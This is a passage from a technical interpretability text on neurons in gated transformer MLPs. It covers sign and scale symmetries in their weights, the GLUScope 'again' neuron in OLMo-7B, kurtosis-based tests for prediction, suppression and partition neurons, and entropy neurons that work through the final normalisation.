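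The reversal also affects attempts to infer a neuron's behaviour from its weights. Raising the input value by 1 raises the activation by 2.86 when the gate value is 3, but lowers it by 0.27 when the gate value is −1. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) measures what each neuron responds to on real text and compares it with what the neuron writes. The paper warns that in gated models the sign of this relation can differ from the sign the weights suggest, because a gate value that is usually negative makes the neuron respond negatively to its own input vector.

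Negative gate values produce weak activations, such as 0.54 compared with 5.7. These small contributions can add up, because negative gate values are the usual case and a layer has thousands of neurons. Researchers have measured their combined effect by ablation. For a single neuron, weak activations matter whenever they occur in different contexts from those that open the gate.

### Why the sign of an output vector means nothing alone

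A gated neuron's weights contain an ambiguity that a GPT-2 neuron's weights don't have. Take any gated neuron and reverse both w_in and w_out. The neuron now adds

Swish(w_gate·x) · (−w_in·x) · (−w_out) = Swish(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x) · w_out

to the residual stream. The two minus signs cancel, so the neuron adds exactly the same vector as before on every possible input. Gerstner and Schütze list this symmetry among the basic properties of gated neurons. OLMo-7B-0424 has 352,256 neurons, and we could reverse any selection of them in this way, which makes 2^352,256 sets of weights that all define the same model. Training ends at one of them more or less by accident.

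The vocabulary effect, W_U·w_out, therefore has an arbitrary sign. If a neuron's output vector raises the logits of year tokens, an equivalent version of the model has an output vector that lowers them. The product of the activation and the vocabulary effect does have a meaningful sign, but computing it requires running the model on text.

When w_out changes sign, so do the cosine between w_gate and w_in and the cosine between w_gate and w_out. The correlation between a gated neuron's activation and that of a GPT-2 neuron also changes sign, so a neuron-by-neuron search should rank matches by absolute correlation. The cosine between w_in and w_out stays the same because both vectors reverse together, so researchers can use it to tell enrichment from depletion neurons. Reversing the gate vector would change the neuron's output, because a gate value of 3 would become −3 and Swish would return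 −0.14 instead of 2.86.

Scale is ambiguous for the same reason. If we multiply w_in by 10 and divide w_out by 10, every activation becomes ten times larger, but the neuron still writes the same vector. An activation of 5 in one neuron can therefore write a vector of the same length as an activation of 0.5 in another. To compare neurons, a tester should multiply each activation by the length of that neuron's w_out. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, tends to keep the lengths of w_in and w_out similar, but it doesn't guarantee this.

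### GLUScope and the "again" neuron

Older tools for browsing neurons, such as Neuroscope, show the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. This suits GPT-2 but can mislead in a gated model. Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to show examples for each sign combination separately.

The GLUScope dataset comes from running OLMo-7B-0424 on a random sample of Dolma, the model's training dataset. The sample had 45,734 texts of at most 1,024 tokens each, or a little over 20 million tokens in total. For every neuron, the dataset records how often each sign combination occurred. For each combination, it also records the averages of four numbers (gate value, Swish of the gate value, input value and activation) and the 16 most extreme examples of each. A text could appear only once in a list, so one repetitive document couldn't fill it. The run took about five days on a single A100 GPU. The GLUScope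 website displays only a selection of the neurons.

Gerstner and Schütze's main example is neuron 31.9634 (neuron 9634 in layer 31, the model's last layer). Its output vector resembles the unembedding vector of "again", and its gate and input vectors, w_gate and w_in, both resemble the negative of that vector. Because w_gate and w_in are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate and input values to usually have the same sign and the activation to be mostly positive.

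Instead, the gate value was positive and the input value negative in 67.7% of cases. The cosine between the gate and input weight vectors is about 0.72, which would produce matching signs about 75% of the time if the residual stream pointed in all directions equally often. It evidently doesn't, so their cosine is a poor substitute for counting signs on real text.

In this most common combination, the neuron subtracts its output vector and so lowers the logit of "again". The strongest examples come just before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". Gerstner and Schütze (2025) suggested that the neuron may be ruling out "again" where a related word fits better. They found no pattern in the two combinations with a positive input value. With both values positive, for example, the strongest activation was on "door" before "often", and the next strongest in "volcanoes" before "body".

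The combination that best fits the neuron's weights has negative gate and input values, and accounts for 17.34% of cases. Its strongest examples are places where "again" is the correct next token or a plausible one, such as after "once". The residual stream already has a component in the "again" direction, and the gate vector points in the "minus again" direction, so the gate value is slightly negative. Swish turns this into a small negative number. The input value is negative for the same reason. Their product is positive, so the neuron adds some more of the "again" direction.

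These activations never exceed 1.58, compared with extremes of 3.48 when both values are positive and −5.12 when only the gate value is. The limit on Swish explains much of the gap. When the gate value is negative, Swish multiplies the input value by at most 0.28 in magnitude, so an activation of 1.58 needs an input value of about −5.7 or lower, and one of 3.48 would need about −12.5 or lower.

### The same neuron with its signs reversed

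Gerstner and Schütze had already described neuron 31.9634 in 2025, and at first sight the two descriptions contradict each other.

| | 2025 description | GLUScope, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| w_gate resembles | minus "again" | minus "again" |
| w_in resembles | "again" | minus "again" |
| w_out resembles | minus "again" | "again" |
| Highest activation | 5.12, before "Meanwhile" | 3.48, on "door" |
| Lowest activation | −3.48, on "door" | −5.12, before words such as "meanwhile" |
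| Activation where "again" fits | weakly negative | weakly positive |

The gate vector is the same in both, while w_in, w_out and every activation have changed sign, as the symmetry implies. The 2025 paper gives cosines of −0.72 for w_gate and w_in, 0.72 for w_gate and w_out, and −0.85 for w_in and w_out. Reversing w_in and w_out flips the sign of the first two and leaves the third unchanged. The cosine of w_gate and w_in becomes 0.72, which matches GLUScope's description of them as highly similar.

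The neuron also adds the same vector to the residual stream under both descriptions. For example, the gate value might be −1 at a position where "again" fits. In the 2025 version, the input value is 2 and the activation is −0.54, so the neuron subtracts 0.54 copies of "minus again", which promotes "again". In the GLUScope version, the input value is −2 and the activation is +0.54, so the neuron adds 0.54 copies of "again".

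### What a list of the largest positive activations leaves out

A common way to interpret a GPT-2 neuron is to look for a theme in the texts with the largest positive activations. For neuron 31.9634 in a gated model, the result of this method depends on the version of the weights. With the 2025 signs, the list starts with places where "Meanwhile" comes next, which suggests a clear theme. With the GLUScope signs, it starts with "door" and "volcanoes", which have no obvious theme. Both lists miss the "again" contexts, whose activations are negative in the 2025 version and positive but too weak to make the list in the GLUScope version. Adding the largest negative activations would give the same examples for both versions, but would still miss "again".

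The six neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined closely in 2025 give a rough idea of how often a positive-only list goes wrong. They picked all six, which are in the last four layers of OLMo-7B, for their clear vocabulary effects, so these are easier cases than most. For five of them, the largest positive activation was bigger than the largest negative one, often by a wide margin. The neuron for "well", for example, ranged from −3.66 to 18.63. The exception, neuron 30.10972, promotes "when" through negative activations. It ranged from −6.14 to 2.67, so a positive-only list would show only the contexts in which it suppresses "when".

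A fixed rule for the signs doesn't solve the problem. One natural rule is to reverse w_in and w_out whenever the cosine between w_gate and w_in is negative, so that the two reading vectors never point in opposing directions. This would make the "when" neuron's larger activations positive, but it would make those of the "again" neuron negative, along with those of neuron 29.4180, which promotes "there" with activations of up to 14.41. The rule would reverse neuron 29.4180 even though its gate and input vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.03.

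Separate lists for the four sign combinations avoid these errors, but they still contain only extreme cases. For neuron 31.9634, both values are negative on about 3.5 million tokens of the sample, and the list for that combination contains only the 16 strongest activations. To claim that the neuron promotes "again" whenever both values are negative, a tester would also need to draw random examples from the rest.

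## Testing for prediction and suppression neurons

The GPT-2 test for prediction and suppression neurons needs only a neuron's output vector and the unembedding matrix, so it runs unchanged on gated models such as Llama. It can still find neurons that affect a small set of tokens. But it no longer shows whether a neuron raises or lowers those tokens' logits, because in a gated model that depends on the sign of the neuron's activation.

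### Three numbers that describe a vocabulary effect

Gurnee and colleagues first compute the cosine between a neuron's output vector and each token's row of W_U. In GPT-2, this gives 50,257 cosines per neuron. The raw product W_U·w_out gives a similar list, but a few tokens whose rows have unusually large norms can dominate it.

The next step reduces the list to three numbers. If c_t is the cosine for token t, V is the number of tokens and μ is the mean cosine, then

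variance = σ² = (1/V) · Σ (c_t − μ)²

skew = (1/V) · Σ (c_t − μ)³ / σ³

kurtosis = (1/V) · Σ (c_t − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Skew is positive when the extreme values lie mostly above the mean and negative when they lie mostly below it. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie very far from the rest, on either side. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract the 3 and report the result as "excess kurtosis".

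Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, and a neuron's output vector has a cosine of 0.5 with one of them and 0 with the other nine. The mean is 0.05, so one value lies 0.45 above it and nine lie 0.05 below it. The variance is 0.0225, so the standard deviation σ is 0.15. The cubed deviations average 0.009, and dividing by σ³ gives a skew of +2.67. The same calculation with fourth powers gives a kurtosis of 8.11. The table compares this neuron with three others.

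| Cosines with ten tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one at 0.5, nine at 0 | 0.0225 | +2.67 | 8.11 | prediction |
| one at −0.5, nine at 0 | 0.0225 | −2.67 | 8.11 | suppression |
| five at 0.2, five at −0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 | partition |
| one at 0.5, one at −0.5, eight at 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | none of the three |

High kurtosis with positive skew marks a prediction neuron, high kurtosis with negative skew marks a suppression neuron, and high variance marks a partition neuron. The tester has to choose the cutoffs for high kurtosis and high variance. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, kept neurons with a kurtosis above 10 when they plotted the skews of neurons in the last four layers of GPT-2 Medium.

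These numbers can't show whether the affected tokens have anything in common. A neuron that raises ten unrelated tokens gets the same kurtosis as one that raises ten spellings of "school", so the tester still has to look at the tokens. Gurnee and colleagues partly automated this with several hundred yes-or-no labels, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each label they computed how much of the variance in a neuron's vocabulary effect disappears once the tokens are split by that label:

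1 − [(1 − β) · σ²(no) + β · σ²(yes)] / σ²

Here β is the share of tokens with the label, and σ²(yes) and σ²(no) are the variances among tokens with and without it. For the first neuron in the table, a label that fits only the raised token scores 1, because neither group has any variance. A label that also fits one of the other tokens scores 0.44.

### The effect of a negative activation

A neuron's effect on the logits at a given token is its activation times its vocabulary effect. For the first neuron in the table, an activation of 2 doubles every value and leaves the skew at +2.67. An activation of −2 also reverses every sign, so the skew becomes −2.67. The kurtosis is 8.11 in both cases, because raising to the fourth power removes the sign.

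A gated neuron can therefore be a prediction neuron in one context and a suppression neuron in another. GPT-2 Medium has separate neurons for raising and lowering the logits of years, but a single neuron in Llama could do both.

Variance and kurtosis stay the same when the activation changes sign or when we flip the signs of w_in and w_out together. We can therefore use a gated model's weights alone to find partition neurons and neurons that affect a small set of tokens. We need activations only to tell prediction neurons from suppression neurons.

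### What the test found in GPT-2

In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the middle of the model. At the very end, suppression neurons suddenly became much more common. The pattern was largely the same in Pythia.

Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to be active just before a year such as "1970". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a token from the set is plausible but not certain. They also found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same kinds of token, which they took as evidence that the model combines several imperfect estimates into a better-calibrated one.

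In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL that raise or lower the logits of tokens ending in "-ing". They trained linear classifiers to predict from these neurons' activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model's own predictions. Classifiers that combined several neurons did better than any single-neuron classifier.

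Searching for neurons that are active before a given word will therefore find both prediction and suppression neurons. A tester can tell them apart only by checking whether their output raises or lowers the word's probability.

### Depth profiles in newer models

Lad and colleagues counted prediction and suppression neurons at each depth to support a theory that language models work in four stages. In the third stage the model assembles candidates for the next token, and in the fourth it removes what it doesn't need. They first studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, which are all ungated. A 2025 revision, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, added two sizes of Llama 3.2 and three of Qwen2.5, which are all gated.

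They report that, across the 16 models, prediction neurons appear around the midpoint, peak at roughly 85% of the model's depth and become rarer in the last 10%, where suppression neurons overtake them. They also compared the final prediction with the one each layer's residual stream would give if the model stopped there. The gap between the two closed fastest where prediction neurons were becoming more common.

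The overtaking is doubtful in gated models. Lad and colleagues classify neurons by the sign of the skew and describe no correction for gated models, where that sign is arbitrary. Training starts from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, and the usual optimisers treat a neuron and its reversed version identically, so each high-kurtosis neuron is equally likely to end up with a positive or a negative skew. In a layer with 400 of them, about 200 would count as prediction neurons, give or take 10 or 20. The two curves should therefore nearly coincide at every depth.

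Raw skew can't show whether suppression neurons overtake prediction neurons in Llama and Qwen. Either the pattern comes from the 11 ungated models, or the gated counts include a sign correction that Lad and colleagues don't mention. The combined count of prediction and suppression neurons avoids this problem because it depends only on kurtosis. It is the number to use from a gated model's depth profile when the treatment of signs isn't explained.

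A smaller problem is that Lad and colleagues describe preparing the weights by centring the output vectors in all 16 models. This is harmless with LayerNorm but not with the RMSNorm in Llama and Qwen. Centring removes only one direction out of a thousand or more, so it probably changes few labels.

The results for Phi are a reason not to compare models by the share of neurons in each family. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons. Those shares are five to eight times as high as in GPT-2 and three to seven times as high as in Pythia, though none of these models is gated. Phi-1 had fewer prediction neurons than the later Phi models, including Phi-1.5, which has the same size and number of layers. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 differ mainly in their training data, which was mostly code for Phi-1. If data can change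 the share this much, a different share in Llama is not evidence that the gate has an effect.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) provides depth profiles for some newer models that run some or all of their layers several times before predicting a token. Ouro 1.4B was trained to run all 24 of its layers four times. Most of the other looped models in the study have a few final layers, called the coda, that run only once. Three of these are conversions of ordinary gated models: Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo-2 1B and TinyLlama. Ouro and Huginn-0125 are also gated. The remaining model, Parcae, draws on the Nanochat codebase, whose feed-forward layers are ungated, so its configuration needs checking before it is classed as gated or ungated.

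In most of the looped models, prediction and suppression neurons are mainly in the coda, but in Ouro, which has no coda, they are in the repeated layers. Blayney and colleagues follow Gurnee and colleagues' classification and mention no sign correction, so only the combined position of the two families is informative. The late position in the converted models is weak evidence because it carries over from the models they were converted from. Ouro is a better test because its developers trained it from scratch as a looped model.

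Ouro also shows a limit of any test that uses only weights. Each neuron runs four times per token, and the test gives it the same label for every pass. But the residual stream goes to the unembedding matrix only after the last pass. After each of the first three, it goes back to the first layer. Blayney and colleagues found that the early layers of the later passes change the stream from a form that W_U can decode into the right answer to one that it can't. A neuron's output that would promote "review" on the fourth pass may have a quite different effect on the first.

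### The count in OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze adapted the test to gated neurons and applied it to all 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B-0424.

| Family | Neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1,319 | 0.37% |
| Suppression | 410 | 0.12% |
| Partition | 1,000 | 0.28% |
| Entropy and attention deactivation | 6 | 0.002% |
| None | 349,521 | 99.2% |

Most of the prediction and suppression neurons were in the final layers, as in GPT-2. Partition neurons followed this pattern less consistently.

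Gerstner and Schütze decided in advance to count the 1,000 neurons with the highest variance as partition neurons, which put the cutoff at 0.0007. The number is therefore not a finding, since this procedure would produce 1,000 partition neurons in any model, even one with random weights. A random direction in OLMo's residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions, would have cosines with a variance of about 0.00024. The cutoff is about three times that, so these neurons do have unusually broad effects on the vocabulary. But a neuron can have high variance without dividing the vocabulary in two, so a tester would also need to plot the cosines and look for a property that separates the two sides, such as the leading space in Gurnee and colleagues' example.

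The arbitrary choice of 1,000 partition neurons also affects the number of prediction and suppression neurons. Gerstner and Schütze found that kurtosis and the size of the skew were highly correlated, so they used only kurtosis to select prediction and suppression neurons. They set the cutoff at an excess kurtosis of 230.97, high enough that no neuron could belong to both this group and the partition group. If they had started with 500 partition neurons, the cutoff would have been the same or lower, and the number of prediction and suppression neurons would have been the same or higher.

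Much of the difference between the cutoff of 231 and GPT-2's cutoff of 10 comes from the width of the models. In a wider residual stream, unrelated vectors are closer to perpendicular, so the same cosine stands out more. If a neuron had a cosine of 0.5 with ten tokens and its other cosines were those of a random direction, its excess kurtosis would be about 12 in GPT-2 Medium, which has 1,024 dimensions, and about 143 in OLMo-7B. Real unembedding vectors aren't random, so these figures are rough, but they show why we can't apply one model's kurtosis cutoff to another and compare the counts.

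By this estimate OLMo's cutoff is still the stricter one, and it excludes neurons that raise a large set of tokens equally. If a neuron raises k out of V tokens by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, its kurtosis is roughly V/k. OLMo has about 50,000 tokens, so a neuron that raised 350 of them equally would have an excess kurtosis of at most about 140. To pass the cutoff, it could raise no more than about 210. A neuron that promoted every year between 1700 and 2050, a standard example from GPT-2, could therefore fail the test in OLMo. The 349,521 neurons in no family may include many that affect large but coherent sets of tokens.

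### The sign rule

To divide the remaining 1,729 neurons into two families, Gerstner and Schütze used the sign of

cos(w_in, w_gate) · skew

If this product is positive, they call the neuron a prediction neuron, and if it is negative, a suppression neuron. The reasoning is that a neuron writes strongly only when its gate value is positive. If the input vector points roughly the same way as the gate vector, the input value will usually be positive then too, and so will the activation, so the skew means the same as it does in GPT-2. If the two vectors point in opposite directions, the activation will usually be negative when the gate value is positive, so the skew means the opposite.

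The rule solves the problem of arbitrary signs. Reversing w_in and w_out changes the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same and equivalent versions of a model get the same labels. The signs of the cosine and the skew are also related. The 1,729 neurons split 1,319 to 410, whereas unrelated signs would have produced two groups of about 865, give or take a few dozen.

The individual labels are much less reliable, and Gerstner and Schütze themselves describe the rule as "not very trustworthy". In most neurons the gate and input vectors are close to perpendicular, so their cosine gives little information about the activation. If the residual stream pointed in all directions equally often, the gate and input values would have the same sign 67% of the time at a cosine of 0.5 and 53% at a cosine of 0.1. On real text the agreement can be much lower, as it is for the "again" neuron.

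The suppression labels look especially weak. For about 700 of the 1,729 neurons, Gerstner and Schütze's breakdown shows whether the cosine between the gate and input vectors is above 0.5 in absolute value. The rule has the strongest evidence for neurons above this threshold, and it labels 137 of them as prediction neurons and none as suppression neurons. Among those that don't exceed the threshold, there are 356 prediction and 207 suppression neurons. The breakdown doesn't give this cosine for the other neurons, which include the remaining 203 suppression neurons. At least half of the 410 suppression labels therefore depend on a weak cosine, and there is no group of neurons for which the rule gives strong evidence of suppression.

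### Five neurons from the last layers

Besides the "again" neuron, Gerstner and Schütze examined five neurons closely. These affect the logits of "review", "well", "these", "when" and "there", along with close variants such as "Review". The table's labels follow from the sign rule, and its last two columns give the most extreme activation in each direction.

| Neuron | Tokens | cos(w_gate, w_in) | Label | Strongest promotion | Strongest suppression |
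|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | "review" | 0.53 | prediction | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| 28.9766 | "well" | 0.48 | prediction | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| 29.10900 | "these" | 0.50 | prediction | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| 30.10972 | "when" | −0.45 | prediction | −6.14 | 2.67 |
| 29.4180 | "there" | −0.03 | suppression | 14.41 | −2.31 |

The "review" and "well" neurons behave much like prediction neurons in GPT-2. The "review" neuron had its largest activation on the line break after a description of an e-book, where the text continues with "Reviews". The "well" neuron had its largest activation on "Oh", where the text continues with ", well". Both times, the residual stream already contains the word as a likely prediction, and the neuron strengthens that prediction.

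The "these" neuron promotes its word under less obvious conditions. Its gate vector responds positively to words such as "today" and "nowadays" and negatively to "these" itself. The neuron therefore promotes "these" when the model is predicting a reference to the present but not yet that word, presumably because "these days" would fit. Its strongest activation came after a sentence about social media tools that "come and go at the drop of a hat", which could naturally have continued with "these days".

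The "when" neuron in OLMo shows most clearly that the skew isn't enough to tell prediction neurons from suppression neurons. Its output vector points away from "when", so in GPT-2 it would be a suppression neuron. But its largest activations are negative, which reverses the output vector and promotes "when". This happens if the residual stream contains time-related words but not "when". If the time-related words are missing too, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further.

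The neuron promoted "when" most strongly after "puts you on multiple webpages at", where the text continues "as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the text is a machine-made paraphrase in which software replaced the "once" of "at once" with a synonym. They found another version online that contains "at when", and many of the neuron's other large negative activations were also on "at" where "at once" would fit. Because the text is abnormal, a tester who saw only the top example might mistakenly conclude that the label was wrong.

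The sign rule fails for the "there" neuron. Gerstner and Schütze selected it as the clearest suppression neuron, but its largest activation comes after "here or", where it promotes "there", the actual next word. The label depended on the sign of a cosine so close to zero that it was little better than chance.

In all five neurons, the maximum for promotion is two to six times as strong as the maximum for suppression. This is weak evidence that gated models contain mostly prediction neurons, though the count of 1,319 to 410 also suggests it. The five aren't a representative sample, because Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons with very high kurtosis and picked each one to represent a different relation between reading and writing vectors. The maximum also doesn't show how often a neuron acts in each direction. The "again" neuron, which they chose in the same way, mostly suppresses its word.

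### Labelling gated neurons by their activations

Judging by OLMo-7B, the weight signature of these neurons carries over. OLMo-7B has neurons that affect a small, coherent set of tokens, and most of them are in the last layers. The combined counts for Llama, Qwen and Ouro are consistent with the same late position. The fixed division into promoting and suppressing neurons doesn't carry over, since the "when" neuron does both. It is still unknown whether promotion dominates until the last layers of a gated model and suppression then takes over, as in GPT-2. Finding out would require labels based on activations.

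One simple way to label a neuron is by its promotion share, the fraction of its total writing that promotes its tokens. This share is P/(P + N), where P is the summed size of all activations that raise those tokens and N is the summed size of all activations that lower them. A value near 1 indicates a prediction neuron, a value near 0 indicates a suppression neuron, and a value in between indicates a neuron that does both. The share is the same for every equivalent version of the weights.

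For OLMo-7B-0424, the GLUScope dataset has most of the data needed. Suppose a neuron's positive activations make its associated tokens more likely, and its records are as follows.

| Gate value | Input value | Share of tokens | Average activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 20% | 1.5 | 0.300 promoting |
| positive | negative | 10% | −0.5 | 0.050 suppressing |
| negative | positive | 40% | −0.05 | 0.020 suppressing |
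| negative | negative | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 promoting |

P is 0.315 and N is 0.070, so the promotion share is 82%. Calculating this share for all 1,729 neurons would show how many of the sign rule's labels are wrong, without running the model again. Plotting the results by layer would be the first proper test of the GPT-2 depth pattern in a gated model.

An average over all text can hide suppression that is rare but important. GPT-2's suppression neurons are most active just before the tokens they suppress, so a tester should also calculate the promotion share for only the positions where the next token belongs to the set. If the share is 82% overall but 20% at those positions, the neuron mostly suppresses its tokens when one of them comes next, and a single label would be inaccurate.

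## Testing for entropy, token-frequency and attention-deactivation neurons

The vocabulary effect identifies prediction and suppression neurons because they strongly change the logits of a few tokens. The three families in this section need other tests. An entropy neuron hardly changes any token's logit relative to the others, so it looks useless when judged by its vocabulary effect. A token-frequency neuron spreads its effect over the whole vocabulary, and an attention-deactivation neuron acts on a later attention head.

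### How an entropy neuron changes confidence

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is the sum of −p·ln(p) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability, and is measured in nats. It is zero when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. If we halve the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0, the probabilities become 51%, 31% and 19%, and the entropy rises to 1.02 nats, while the ranking stays the same.

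An entropy neuron gets this result by making the residual stream longer. Suppose the part of the stream that W_U responds to has length 10, and the stream has no component in the directions that W_U ignores. If the neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 in those directions, the total length becomes the square root of 10² + 17.3², or about 20. The final normalisation then divides by twice as much as before, so the part that W_U responds to comes out half as large. In Llama, every logit halves exactly. In GPT-2, LayerNorm's learned offset also adds a fixed amount to each logit, and that amount doesn't shrink.

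Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the mechanism in neuron 23.945 of GPT-2 Medium. Its weights were among the largest in the model, yet its effect on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than that of any other neuron. When they fixed its activation at increasingly high values, the divisor in the final normalisation and the entropy of the next-token distribution both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed.

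If the mechanism depends on the normalisation, removing the normalisation should disable the neurons. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the varying divisor in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, and kept training the model so it could adjust. With a fixed divisor, increasing the norm of the residual stream no longer shrinks the logits.

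The same three neurons were the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after LayerNorm was removed. In the original model, fixing any of them at its average activation increased the loss, which is the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. In the model without LayerNorm, it had no effect. Baroni and colleagues also trained a control copy for the same length of time with LayerNorm in place, and the effect in that copy was much weaker than in the original. The extra training therefore explains part of the reduction, but the effect disappeared completely only in the model without LayerNorm.

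The altered model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy widened. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the lost entropy neurons account for only some of this overconfidence, so a difference in confidence between two models isn't evidence of a difference in their entropy neurons.

### When a longer stream means a negative activation

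In the example above, the stream had nothing in the ignored directions to begin with, so adding or subtracting the neuron's vector would have lengthened it equally. Usually something is already there. If n is the part of the stream in the ignored directions, and the neuron writes a·w_out entirely within them, the squared length of the stream changes by

a²·|w_out|² + 2a·(n·w_out)

where a is the activation. The first term is always positive. The second is positive or negative depending on whether the neuron writes along n or against it.

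Suppose the responsive part of the stream has length 10 and the ignored part has length 6. If the neuron adds 4 in the direction of the ignored part, the stream's length grows from 11.7 to 14.1, and the logits shrink by 18%. If it subtracts 4, the length falls to 10.2 and the logits grow by 14%, which makes the model more confident. If it subtracts 16, it overshoots, and the length is 14.1 again.

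In GPT-2, separate neurons do these two jobs. Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 22.2882, in the second-to-last layer, writes in nearly the opposite direction to neuron 23.945 (cosine −0.886), and that raising the activation of 22.2882 lowers entropy. A gated neuron can write with either sign, so a single neuron in Llama could do both jobs. Gurnee and colleagues also found that raising the activation of 23.945 sometimes lowered entropy. The second term in the formula could explain this, but they didn't establish the cause.

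The sign matters much less for finding the neurons. The tests below measure how much of the output vector lies in the ignored directions and how much the loss changes, whether up or down, and neither result changes if we flip the signs of both w_in and w_out. A tester needs signed activations only to say whether a neuron raises or lowers entropy, and should then measure the change in entropy separately for positive and negative activations. Otherwise, a neuron that raises entropy by 0.1 nats on half of all tokens and lowers it by 0.1 nats on the other half would appear to have no effect on average.

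### Finding candidates from the weights

One way to find candidate entropy neurons is to look for last-layer neurons whose vocabulary effect has very low variance. High values of the same variance identify partition neurons. Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons in GPT-2 Small that combined low variance with a long output vector. Weight decay penalises long vectors during training, so a neuron that keeps one while hardly changing the logits presumably does something useful in another way.

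The other way is to identify the directions that W_U ignores and measure how much of each neuron's output vector lies in them. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the unembedding matrix as

W_U = U·Σ·Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and GPT-2 Small has 768 of them. Each has a singular value, listed in Σ, which is the length of the logit vector that one unit of that direction produces. Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have practically no effect on the logits. They call these directions the effective null space, and all six of their neurons write almost exclusively into it.

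The share of an output vector that lies in the null space is

ρ = |V₀ᵀ·w_out| / |w_out|

where V₀ contains the k directions with the smallest singular values. If w_out has a component of 3 outside the null space and one of 4 inside it, its length is 5 and ρ is 0.8. A random vector has a ρ of about √(k/d) in a residual stream with d dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues used k = 12 for GPT-2 Small and k = 40 for LLaMA2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, so the chance levels are about 0.13 and 0.10. A larger k raises every neuron's ρ, and values from studies with different choices of k aren't comparable.

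W_U first needs its usual preparation, including centring. Centring matters here because a direction that adds the same amount to every logit would otherwise have a large singular value.

A high ρ is much weaker evidence in earlier layers, because later layers can read what the neuron writes even if W_U can't. Stolfo and colleagues note that earlier research linked the same bottom directions to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to focus on the first token. A middle-layer neuron that writes to these directions may therefore control attention instead of confidence.

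### Freezing the normalisation

The weights show only that a neuron could work through the normalisation. To measure whether it does, Stolfo and colleagues compare two versions of the same ablation. In both, they replace the neuron's activation with its average and record the absolute change in loss at each token. In one, the final normalisation recalculates its divisor as usual, which gives the neuron's total effect. In the other, they freeze the divisor at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is

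1 − direct effect / total effect

If an ablation changes the loss by 0.05 nats on average, but by only 0.01 with the divisor frozen, then 80% of the effect goes through the divisor. The method works equally well with RMSNorm, where the divisor is the root mean square.

Stolfo and colleagues compared the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons from the same model, using 25,600 tokens of web text. The random neurons had nearly equal total and direct effects. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it.

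Random controls are necessary because other parts of the model also affect the divisor. Baroni and colleagues compared frozen and unfrozen estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, and the frozen estimates were off by an average of about half the true effect. A tester should also report the total effect next to the share, since a share of 80% means little for a neuron whose ablation barely changes the loss.

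### Entropy neurons in Llama 2 and Gemma

Stolfo and colleagues ran the full test on two gated models, LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B, and on several ungated ones. In every model, some last-layer neurons wrote mainly into the null space of W_U. In LLaMA2 7B, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect passing through the normalisation. Ablating them changed the entropy but rarely changed the top-ranked token. Entropy neurons therefore meet both requirements for carrying over, a matching weight signature and the predicted effect under ablation.

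Normalisation accounted for roughly 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. Gating doesn't explain the difference, because each group includes a gated model (LLaMA2 and Gemma). The type of normalisation doesn't explain it either, because both of those models use RMSNorm.

Dropout may explain some of the variation between models. GPT-2 and Phi-2 were trained with dropout and Pythia without it, while the settings for LLaMA2 and Gemma are unknown. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values in W_U, and the difference was largest among the ten or so smallest values. Their explanation is that dropout deletes random values, which encourages the model to store the same information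 in several places and leaves some directions of W_U unused. A larger null space gives entropy neurons more directions to write to. But the comparison covered only W_U, so it doesn't show that dropout produces more or stronger entropy neurons.

The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B was 31.3228, in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues ablated it by clipping, which lowers any above-average activation to the average. Entropy fell markedly, and the loss decreased where the model's prediction was right and increased where it was wrong. The neuron thus works as a hedge, raising the loss slightly when the model is right and reducing it when the model is confidently wrong. Neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small has the same effect.

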